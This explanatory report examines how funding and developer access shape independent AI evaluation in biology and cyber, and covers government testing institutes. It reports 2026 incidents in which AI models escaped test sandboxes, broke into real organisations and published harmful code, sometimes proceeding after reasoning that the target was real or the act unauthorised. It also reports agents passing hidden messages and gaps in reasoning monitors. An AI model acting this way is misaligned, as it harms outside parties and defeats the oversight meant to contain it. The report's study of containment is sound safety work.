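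The Frontier Model Forum had also announced, in *Latest from the FMF*, that a board of biosafety and national security experts would review all results before publication, and that this review would determine whether and when they were released. Two of the board's ten members represented funders, including the forum itself, which the AI developers run. Hong and colleagues write that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

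There is no sign that the board or the forum softened anything. Still, a trial that finds little danger is easier to publish than one that finds a lot. If a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the board would have good reason to withhold the details, and the public might learn of the danger only in outline.

Money also could not make the trial keep pace with new model releases. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, then gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. By publication, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which no participant had used.

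Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that a newer model, Claude Fable 5, could give significant uplift to a malicious actor. This is Anthropic's own assessment and covers a different kind of user from the 2025 trial, but it means the trial should not reassure anyone about current models.

Righetti proposes running a trial every six months and using it to check the quicker tests that developers run on each release. At the cost of the first trial, that would be $3.8 million a year, which the larger funders could easily afford. He points out that the plan works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a release, as they can for a model on their own servers, and if the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A trial of 700 people in a laboratory that holds 153 would take five rounds of eight weeks, longer than the six months between trials, unless the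 funders paid for more laboratories.

### A test that few people may see

Hong and colleagues chose models for the trial partly by their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio released in 2025. According to its paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio found many of the question writers by talking to virologists at a conference. The writers had nearly six years of research experience on average. Each question presents a laboratory experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

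Sixty-eight experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew the other's identity. SecureBio also gave the questions to non-experts with web search and threw out those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with pictures.

SecureBio gave virologists questions in the areas they considered their strengths, and they scored 22.1% on average. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and outscored 94% of the virologists on the same questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. The first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the result.

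According to SecureBio, experts scored only 22% on a test written by experts because each answer is a consensus among a few virologists, which a single virologist often misses. A model comes closer because it has learned from the writing of the whole field. In practice a virologist can ask colleagues, so a group of experts would be a fairer comparison. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $37,000 in March 2025 to measure how such a group does on the test.

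The test also measures how well a model can help with laboratory problems, rather than how dangerous it is. SecureBio says the test covers only standard methods that researchers use every day for good purposes. SecureBio left out general laboratory methods, along with a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

Developers rely heavily on the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's, and that the VCT was among the three most common. OpenAI included it in the outside testing of GPT-5.

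SecureBio does not publish the full set. The Frontier Model Forum, whose AI Safety Fund helped pay for it, announced that safety teams, regulators and academics working on AI and biological safety could obtain it, but gave no detailed conditions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who run SecureBio and its AI team, report in *SecureBio AI* that the organisation also licenses its evaluations to several leading developers. SecureBio keeps other tests private, including the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers pathogens that biosecurity experts chose for their potential use as weapons.

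### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The year before the VCT came out, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) openly published a test of this kind in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The name stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test is a set of multiple-choice questions that anyone can download and rerun. They filtered out sensitive material first, so that the questions would measure knowledge close to the dangerous kind without revealing the dangerous knowledge itself. The set has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). Because the questions were public, that paper could use them to test a new way of making models forget hazardous knowledge.

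The VCT would be harder to release in this way. SecureBio chose questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, which makes the test useful but also means that publishing the answers would make practical knowledge easier to find. Developers might also train on the published answers, deliberately or by accident, and later scores would then reflect memory instead of skill. This second problem applies to harmless tests too, but either is a fair reason to keep the answers private.

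It is less clear how much misuse secrecy prevents here. SecureBio had already removed the most hazardous material, and the rest concerns routine methods. Anyone who wants help with those methods can ask a public model that scores well on the test, if its safeguards allow. The case for secrecy is much stronger for a test about pathogens that someone might use as weapons.

Keeping the questions secret makes results hard to check. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of the model Beam, describes a test of 279 questions but reports results only for the 107 that need no pictures. SecureBio's 2025 set had 322 questions, 101 of which needed no pictures. The expert baseline for the text-only questions was 21.1%, close to SecureBio's original figure. SecureBio has probably revised the set, but readers without access to it can't tell which questions changed or whether Beam's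 score is comparable with older ones. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answers. If some of those answers are wrong, outsiders can't find the errors.

SecureBio reduces this drawback by publishing scores. In 2026 it launched a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies on more than a dozen measures over three years, all tested in the same way. Epoch AI noted that question sets are easier to interpret than other biological evaluations, because developers usually publish some example questions but disclose too little about their other tests for readers to know what the results mean. A closed test with published scores and a few sample questions is therefore more transparent than much of developers' own testing.

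The rules on access do not exclude newcomers outright. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models on eight benchmarks, including the text-only part of the VCT, with ten runs of each. The best score on that part rose more than fourfold over the period, which ended in April 2025. But Justen already had connections in the field. He helped write the WMDP questions, and he sat on the committee that ruled on attendance in Active Site's trial with Jasper Götting, who helped write the VCT. Such connections are common in a small field. An unknown group from a country with few virologists would presumably find it harder to show that it can be trusted.

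Most of this knowledge is not legally classified the way nuclear weapons designs are, so those who hold it mostly set the rules themselves. The Frontier Model Forum delayed releasing another test, about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats by the firm Nemesys Insights, until a review of its information hazards. Researchers have also proposed rules for the data and tools behind AI models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a framework to control data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads, because training AI models on such data could make dangerous pathogens easier to design. Some developers already voluntarily leave virology data out of training, but others can still use whatever is on the web. More than 100 scientists have asked for tighter controls.

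*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that providers of biology-specific AI tools limit who can use them. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the laboratory trial, also funded this work. A philanthropist can pay people to write such rules, but the owners of the data and tools decide whether to adopt them.

### When the public model won't answer

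An evaluator who has the VCT still needs a model that will answer it. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a safety classifier that sent almost all biology questions to Opus 5, a less capable model. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly for everyday health and education questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

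A virology test run on the public version of Fable 5 would therefore largely measure Opus 5. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, notes that Opus 5 completed biology tasks in its benchmarks when the safeguards intervened, and that this probably lowered the scores.

Testers can avoid this if the developer gives them a helpful-only model or switches the classifiers off. In the Active Site trial, the three companies' models ran without classifiers, and company staff helped with design and operations. OpenAI says that outside biology testers received versions of GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. It also gave a helpful-only model to a panel of experts, who tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a novice compared with someone like themselves. OpenAI let some testers use its models without storing their data, which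 matters when the questions are hazardous or secret.

The companies also run exemption schemes for working biologists. For its main models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to vetted organisations with a legitimate research purpose. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* serves select institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI released a separate model, GPT-Rosalind, its most capable for the life sciences, to select business customers in April 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *Request access* describes the preview as a limited release to eligible institutions. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September.

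| Scheme | Who may use it | What it allows | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | Main models for approved biology research | The organisation must have controls against insider threats and report misuse within 24 hours; OpenAI can end access at its discretion |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | More detailed answers on dual-use biology | Answers linked to weapons stay blocked |
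| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions, by application | OpenAI's most capable life-sciences model | Research that OpenAI considers beneficial, with strong security |
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | A first group of vetted US organisations | Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research | All other safeguards stay on |

These schemes are a poor fit for evaluators. A safety group could probably apply to OpenAI's, because its approved uses include biosafety and biosecurity work. But testing whether a model would help an attacker requires asking what an attacker would ask, and that material stays blocked. An exemption of this kind would suit a trial with safe stand-in tasks, such as Active Site's. A direct test of dangerous knowledge still requires a helpful-only model, which the developer gives to far fewer people.

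OpenAI's trusted access terms also allow it to suspend an organisation without a refund, and they require the organisation to cover the costs if someone sues OpenAI because the organisation broke the rules. These terms are reasonable for a drug company, but they add to the pressure on an evaluator to keep good relations with the company it is testing.

Developers have good reason to vet users. Anthropic cut off several users in 2026 whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, according to *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide, citing the New York Times). They had bypassed restrictions on where Claude is available and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they meant harm, and a classifier that sees one question at a time would be even less able to tell. SecureBio recommends that public models withhold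 expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, while legitimate researchers keep access under more oversight.

But the checks favour large institutions. A small group may have no service agreement, security department or named person to watch for insider threats. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one anonymous user complains that researchers in small university laboratories often pay for personal accounts and cannot get organisational access. One complaint is weak evidence of how often this happens, though the application terms make it plausible. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to admit partners abroad. Until they are admitted, testers in London or Nairobi cannot use Mythos 5.1 for biology through the programme, whatever their budgets.

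### What money changed

Grants have added capable organisations in biology, with larger gains than in pre-release testing of general models. Active Site now knows how to run a trial that nobody had run at that size. SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025, the year SecureBio received a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). SecureBio also received several grants from the Frontier Model Forum, including one for security work, won a contract with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and took part in another for the EU's AI Office. Righetti estimates that the VCT cost about $0.4 million, less than a quarter of the price of the trial. Paying a similar amount for a second, independent test would do more to check SecureBio's results than giving SecureBio further grants.

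SecureBio earns licence income from the companies whose models it tests. Philanthropy could replace that income if the dependence became a problem, but the licences also bring the tests into developers' decision-making, which a grant could not guarantee.

Free access to models has not removed the limits on biology, which were already a bigger obstacle than price for users of the following two programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announces 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions and up to $50,000 in credits per project, but biologists and chemists on the plan can use only the Opus models for their research. The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments* reports that OpenAI pays the access costs for its Rosalind Biodefense programme, but only for developers and government partners it has selected.

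SecureBio got only four working days with OpenAI's new model, Astra, although its AI team had tripled in size the year before. Even a much larger team could not have run a laboratory trial in that time. Active Site's trial took eight weeks and was run on models that the public could already use.

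## Cyber tests that reached real systems in 2026

Biology tests are hazardous mainly because of what people could learn from them, but a cyber test can do damage while it is running, because some of the computers the model attacks may turn out to be real. In 2026, models repeatedly reached real systems during tests run by a specialist firm, a government institute and OpenAI. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and resumed them only under stricter rules.

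Many cyber evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises. Evaluators hide secret text, called the flag, on a machine in a simulated network, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. A cyber range is a larger simulation that resembles a real organisation's network. As in biology, evaluators want a model without its usual safety classifiers, because these would block requests to write malware.

Containment then has to make up for the missing safeguards, which can greatly reduce risk. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in one cyber test when they ran with ChatGPT's standard software and instructions. But a perfectly sealed test is less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. CyberScoop reported that the security company Irregular argues controlled internet access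 is "at times critical for realistic evaluations".

### An open connection at Irregular

Claude models broke into three real organisations from Irregular's test environments, which were supposed to be sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

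Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually concluded that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. Early in that run, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but it stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

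Models from OpenAI and Meta also broke into outside organisations during Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) said that, in its case, a fictional target again shared its name with a real website. None of these models had to escape the test environment, because its internet connection was already open.

The earliest of the Claude incidents dated from April, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when it went back through 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs had reached real systems, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. If it had checked a random tenth of them, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been

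$$1-0.9^6 \approx 47\%.$$

Omer Nevo, a co-founder of Irregular, told CTech that the models sometimes went astray only after hundreds of steps. A few trial runs therefore probably would not have revealed the problem. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet would have exposed it immediately, because the connection was always open.

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The post did not give the total number of incidents, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". Irregular argued that the cases were not materially separate because they came from a single evaluation scenario. This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three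 incidents involved a different scenario.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment inside the company's own research systems. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had cut the environment off from the internet except for a service that installed software packages (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, because they had inferred that it might host the test's answers.

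OpenAI had several chances to stop the Hugging Face break-in. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving messages for one another. On 5 July the security team opened an incident after agents had overloaded the package service, but the people in charge did not know how significant the other team's observations were. They rebuilt the service and restarted the cyber tests. By 8 July the agents were online again, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the warning signs as missed or not acted on.

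OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The choice of tasks also contributed. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about

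$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task appeared impossible. In some cases their reasoning recorded that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised, and they went ahead anyway.

### The UK institute's deliberate connection

The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. On 25 July it started a test in which the agents had to break through three connected simulated networks. The prompt listed the networks they could attack and several off-limits systems, but it did not cover what they could do on the open internet.

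The institute identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which used a login token that another company's agent had left in public, opened accounts with outside services, and made attack code reachable from the internet. The code did not work, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system retrieved it. The other 17 events involved another company's models, and Anthropic has confirmed that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's testing.

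The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. It told The Record that no harm had occurred. It published the number of events, the models involved and the detection times, and committed to an independent review. Woodward's complaint about Irregular would not apply to the institute's report.

EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026) describes another case, at the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, where an allowlist (a list of permitted connections) was too permissive. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by its Gemini model, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised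 actions, in training as well as evaluations, that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and says that about half affected an outside party. He thinks the true number of incidents is probably over 80.

### The halt and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and had resumed both internal and external ones by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The pause on external tests covered unreleased models generally, so it would also have stopped evaluators who had nothing to do with the incidents. More funding would not have let them run those tests during the pause. The pause may not have covered Mythos 5, since the UK institute started its own test of that model two days after the halt.

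Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it says it also follows. The judgements in the right-hand column are inferences from what each practice requires.

| What Anthropic asks for | Who could meet it |
| --- | --- |
| By default, a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) with no internet access and a connection only to the model; access keys kept outside; a check of all this before every evaluation | Any group with a capable security engineer |
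| If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, work with Anthropic to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt runs that leave the agreed scope | A few well-staffed organisations at most; the UK institute took three days to notice a problem |
| Before testing, have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox | Groups with enough time and tokens, which the developer allots |
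| Confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle | Groups that planted the weakness themselves or know a solution; nobody, for a problem that is still open |
| State the targets, permitted actions and network limits in every prompt, as instructions | Anyone |
| Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously, with a monitor that alerts a person and ends any run that leaves its scope | Groups that can pay for the monitoring, if the developer lets them see the reasoning |

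Most of these practices respond to specific failures. The rule about instructions exists because Anthropic had told Claude "you have no internet access", which was false and may have led the model to doubt that the systems it found were real. Anthropic now wants evaluators to write "you should not access the internet", which still applies if the connection is open.

The escape test is the hardest for an outside group to fit in, because it requires the model they are about to evaluate and Anthropic wants it done at length before the evaluation begins. An evaluator with five days of access who spends two testing the sandbox has three left for the evaluation. Practising on an older public model would save time, but the new model may find weaknesses that the older one could not.

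The condition that tasks be solvable also has a drawback. Read strictly, it would exclude tasks without a known answer, which evaluators need if they want to know whether a model can do something nobody has done before. There is still a good reason for the condition, because OpenAI's figures suggest that impossible tasks provoke some of the worst behaviour.

OpenAI has been less specific than Anthropic about what it expects of outside testers. On 4 August it said it would review how it agrees the scope of tests, decides on requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and sets expectations for isolation, credentials, monitoring, stopping a test and reporting incidents. Three days later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it promised to give its testing partners recommended security controls but did not list them. A new organisation could use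 Anthropic's list to plan its budget before approaching the company, but it would have to ask OpenAI for its requirements.

OpenAI's internal rules give some idea of what it might ask of outside evaluators. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitor that detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages several teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers, which would add $20,000 to an evaluation with a $100,000 computing bill. A small group would find the response time harder to meet, because a team of three that ran tests overnight would need each person on call every third night.

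In October, three US agencies, NIST (standards), the National Security Agency and CISA (cybersecurity), published ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and evaluation. They advise organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. They also recommend using single-use computing infrastructure and starting a run only when leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment. A small evaluator could use the practices as a free checklist, but following them does not entitle anyone to test a model.

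Some of the remaining risk lies in the models. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, then a month later said they reflected both. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for it, including a deliberately misconfigured exercise that has no permitted solution. Outside evaluators of a new model therefore cannot rely on the developer to know how hard it will try to escape the test environment.

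### The price of realistic material

Evaluators also need realistic targets, such as undisclosed software flaws. Chris Canal of EquiStamp would have to buy these for his harder cyber benchmark, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. He told Axios that one leading AI company dismissed the problem and said its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead.

That would be cheap for the company, but it would let a model without safeguards probe systems whose owners had not agreed to it, just as the organisations that Claude broke into had not. Buying a flaw and testing the model on a private copy of the software avoids this. It also gives the evaluator a known solution, so the task meets Anthropic's condition that challenges be solvable.

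Buying flaws also creates problems. If the evaluator reports a flaw to the software's maker, the maker will fix it and may publish it, and it could end up in later models' training data. If the evaluator doesn't report it, everyone who uses the software stays exposed. The evaluator may also lose control of the secret the first time a closed model solves the task, because the solution passes through the developer's servers. A developer could agree not to store the data, as OpenAI did for some biology testers, but the evaluator would again depend on the developer.

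The price of undisclosed flaws matters less for most tests. Evaluators can plant invented weaknesses in a simulated network for the cost of the labour, and the Claude incidents involved only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Undisclosed flaws are worth buying mainly to test whether a model has reached the highest level of danger. OpenAI's threshold for Critical cyber capability, for example, includes developing working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. An evaluator with $200,000 could buy two to four flaws, which is very few for judging performance across "many" systems.

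Developers may soon have lower testing costs than outsiders. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models found several previously unknown flaws on their own, and OpenAI can use its models to find more for its tests in software it is allowed to attack. An outside evaluator would need access to an equally strong model without safeguards to do the same.

### Vetted access to cyber models

Some organisations can get such a model through schemes for defenders. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release Mythos to the public because the model could find and exploit flaws, some of them decades old. It offered a preview to about 50 companies and organisations that manage critical software through its Project Glasswing programme, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Anthropic allows Mythos users to share cyber threats*. OpenAI opened its Trusted Access for Cyber Program to Hugging Face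 after the breach. In August, it also expanded its Daybreak Cyber Partner Program to bring its cyber models into security companies' products and services (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

These schemes could be more useful to evaluators than their biology counterparts. Anthropic's partners use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, which is close to what an evaluator needs. But Anthropic chooses the partners, and it chose the first group for the software they maintain. A small research group that maintains no critical software would have a weak case for joining, however good its tests were.

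An evaluator without a place has to use the public version, and its safeguards are getting stronger. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests in the company's own set of attempts to get around the safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk get refusals on a broader range of requests, and an independent tester who asks what an attacker would ask might be classed as higher risk.

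A government can also block access to models. In 2026 the United States imposed export controls on Anthropic's most cyber-capable models and later lifted them. The Record reported that more than 100 security professionals signed a letter, organised by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, warning that the controls would take the best tools away from defenders. Such controls could cut off an evaluator outside the United States even if the developer wanted to share the model.

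### Who can afford containment?

The organisations that failed at containment had far more resources than a new evaluator would. OpenAI and Anthropic have large security teams, and the UK institute is a government body. Irregular specialises in this work, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as trusted by top AI labs. A shortage of money is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause of the failures.

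Several of the mistakes would also have been easy to prevent. Irregular or Anthropic could have checked the connection, and the UK institute could have written a clearer prompt. OpenAI had already built its monitors and needed to switch them on for evaluations, though running them takes compute. A small team that runs a few hundred tests and reads every transcript might do better than a large one that runs 141,006 and reads only a sample of the transcripts, so developers have good reason not to treat size as evidence of safety.

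But care would not have stopped OpenAI's models from using an unknown flaw in the software that contained them. Protection against that requires several layers of isolation, monitoring that can intervene immediately, and people who can respond. Much of this cost is the same whether an evaluator runs two tests a year or twenty. If the fixed cost is $F$ a year and each test adds $v$, then for $n$ tests a year

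$$\text{average cost per test} = \frac{F}{n}+v.$$

If the yearly fixed cost $F$ were $600,000 and the added cost of each test $v$ were $50,000 (both figures are invented), an evaluator running 20 tests a year would pay $80,000 per test, and one running two would pay $350,000. The smallest grants in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, about $200,000, would not cover this fixed cost for one year, but the largest would cover it for several.

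Record-keeping adds to the fixed cost. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that an evaluator should record the configuration behind every run, so that it can tell clients whether a fault found months later affected their tests. A newcomer could probably build this in from the start more cheaply than an established firm could add it to old systems. Legal risk is harder to budget for. The Record notes that the incidents could raise questions under computer misuse and data protection laws, and a claim from a hacked company would be much harder for a nonprofit with ten staff to survive than for OpenAI.

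Reputation also matters. After the incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would continue working with Irregular, which they knew well and which had cooperated with their investigations. A new evaluator whose first test broke into a real company might not get to run another. Stricter rules are justified because people outside the tests were harmed, but the rules will probably favour the evaluators that developers already use unless newcomers get help meeting them.

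### Shared ranges and containment tools

A public body or nonprofit could help by maintaining a shared test range for many evaluators. With the same invented figures, ten groups that each ran two tests a year could split the $600,000 and pay $80,000 per test, the same as the large evaluator. The range would not need a copy of the model, because it could connect to the developer's servers through a single controlled link. Developers could inspect one facility thoroughly instead of ten small ones, which would also save their staff some work.

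NIST has launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on data it keeps sequestered, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The programme could help keep test questions secret, but it is not a range where outside groups could safely run attacks. OpenAI has said it will bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers to agree on shared practices. Irregular plans to publish a white paper on secure cyber evaluations, but as of August it had given no date.

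The incidents also show the danger of sharing test environments. Irregular's environment was in effect shared by three competing developers, and the same kind of mistake gave models from all three access to the internet. A fault in a shared range could affect every evaluator using it, and developers might then halt all tests there. A shared range would need a second group to attack it regularly and an operator willing to publish its failures in as much detail as the UK institute did.

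Free containment software lets evaluators share development costs without running every test in one place. Small groups can already build on the UK institute's Inspect, and more public tools for isolating and monitoring agents would spare each group from writing its own. But models could read the code too. Once they were online, some of OpenAI's agents read ExploitGym's paper and public code to work out how it would grade them. A model could study a public sandbox in the same way, and any flaw it found might affect many evaluators running the same version. Openness also lets more people find and fix flaws first, which is probably worth the risk if evaluators install the fixes promptly.

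A grant could pay for a range or the tools. Either would lower the cost of meeting a developer's conditions and be a better use of money than having each new group build its own sandbox.

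## Government institutes: the UK, the US and the EU

A government could run a shared test range more easily than most nonprofits could, because it can pay for secure buildings and already employs people with security clearances. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Union's AI Office all have public money, but they have had very different success in getting access to unreleased models.

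The UK institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The US center belongs to the Commerce Department, which recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tests the most restricted cyber models.

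| | UK AI Security Institute | US center | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Money | About $80 million a year; another £120 million promised in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Total unclear; about €9 million for outside contractors in a 2025 tender |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Unclear; no permanent director | 36 people when enforcement began |
| Computing | Dedicated access to public computing, which the government has promised to guarantee | Unclear | Unclear |
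| Agreements with developers | Voluntary, with the major frontier developers | Voluntary, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | OpenAI shares a cyber model; Anthropic negotiated access for ENISA |
| Secret information | Can use national security information in its tests | Cleared experts from other agencies; testing in classified environments | Member states keep their own intelligence and vet EU officials |
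| Power to demand a model | None | None | Yes, since 2 August 2026 |
| Strongest model tested before release | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Mythos and Fable; Gemini 4 Argon under test in October | Unreleased models that it does not name | None confirmed |

The British staff figure comes from DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. The budget figure is inferred from *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report on ABC News, which puts the US center's allocation at about one-eighth of the UK institute's.

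The US center had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, while DSIT says the UK institute has tested more than 30 models. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the American one may include several evaluations of the same model, and neither shows how thorough the tests were. Still, the counts differ far less than the two budgets, which differ eightfold.

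### How the British and Americans got in

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. When the US institute signed its first ones, with Anthropic and OpenAI, NIST said it planned to work closely with the UK institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The developers were therefore offered something in return for access from the beginning. The two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

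OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that in July 2025 the US center found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The center's team had early access, which helped it understand how the system was built. It first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

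The British work ran from May 2025 until GPT-5 came out in August. The institute attacked a prototype of OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened the prototype, and the institute attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models as well as the inside information that helped it find a jailbreak in GPT-5's safeguards. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans abusive accounts, so the testers could continue after attempts that would have got an ordinary user banned. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, a successful attack required sophisticated techniques, and developing one set off many warnings.

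This account comes from OpenAI, which wants to advertise the partnership, but the fixes are specific enough to show why a company would invite these testers back. OpenAI says the institutes' expertise in AI and national security was critical. Funding helped here because the UK institute had to hire those experts before it could offer their findings.

Government testers can also use secret information. The UK AI Security Institute writes in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that working out how a model could lead to real harm often requires highly sensitive information about methods of attack and the people who might use them. A state body may have intelligence about what terrorists are trying to do that a private evaluator lacks.

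Experts from several agencies take part in the US center's evaluations and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, according to NIST. Developers frequently give the center models with reduced safeguards or none, and the May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support testing in classified environments. The center can therefore test a model without its usual refusals on questions that most outside evaluators are not allowed to see.

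A government institute can still run out of time like any other tester. In its early account, the British institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, the institute spends another one to two weeks on custom prompting, new attacks and some work by experts. The deepest tier, which can include uplift studies, takes several weeks. The institute had a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it could hardly have gone beyond the first tier, however many people it employed.

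### A request from Washington

A third party could interrupt the UK institute's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which cites Politico. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

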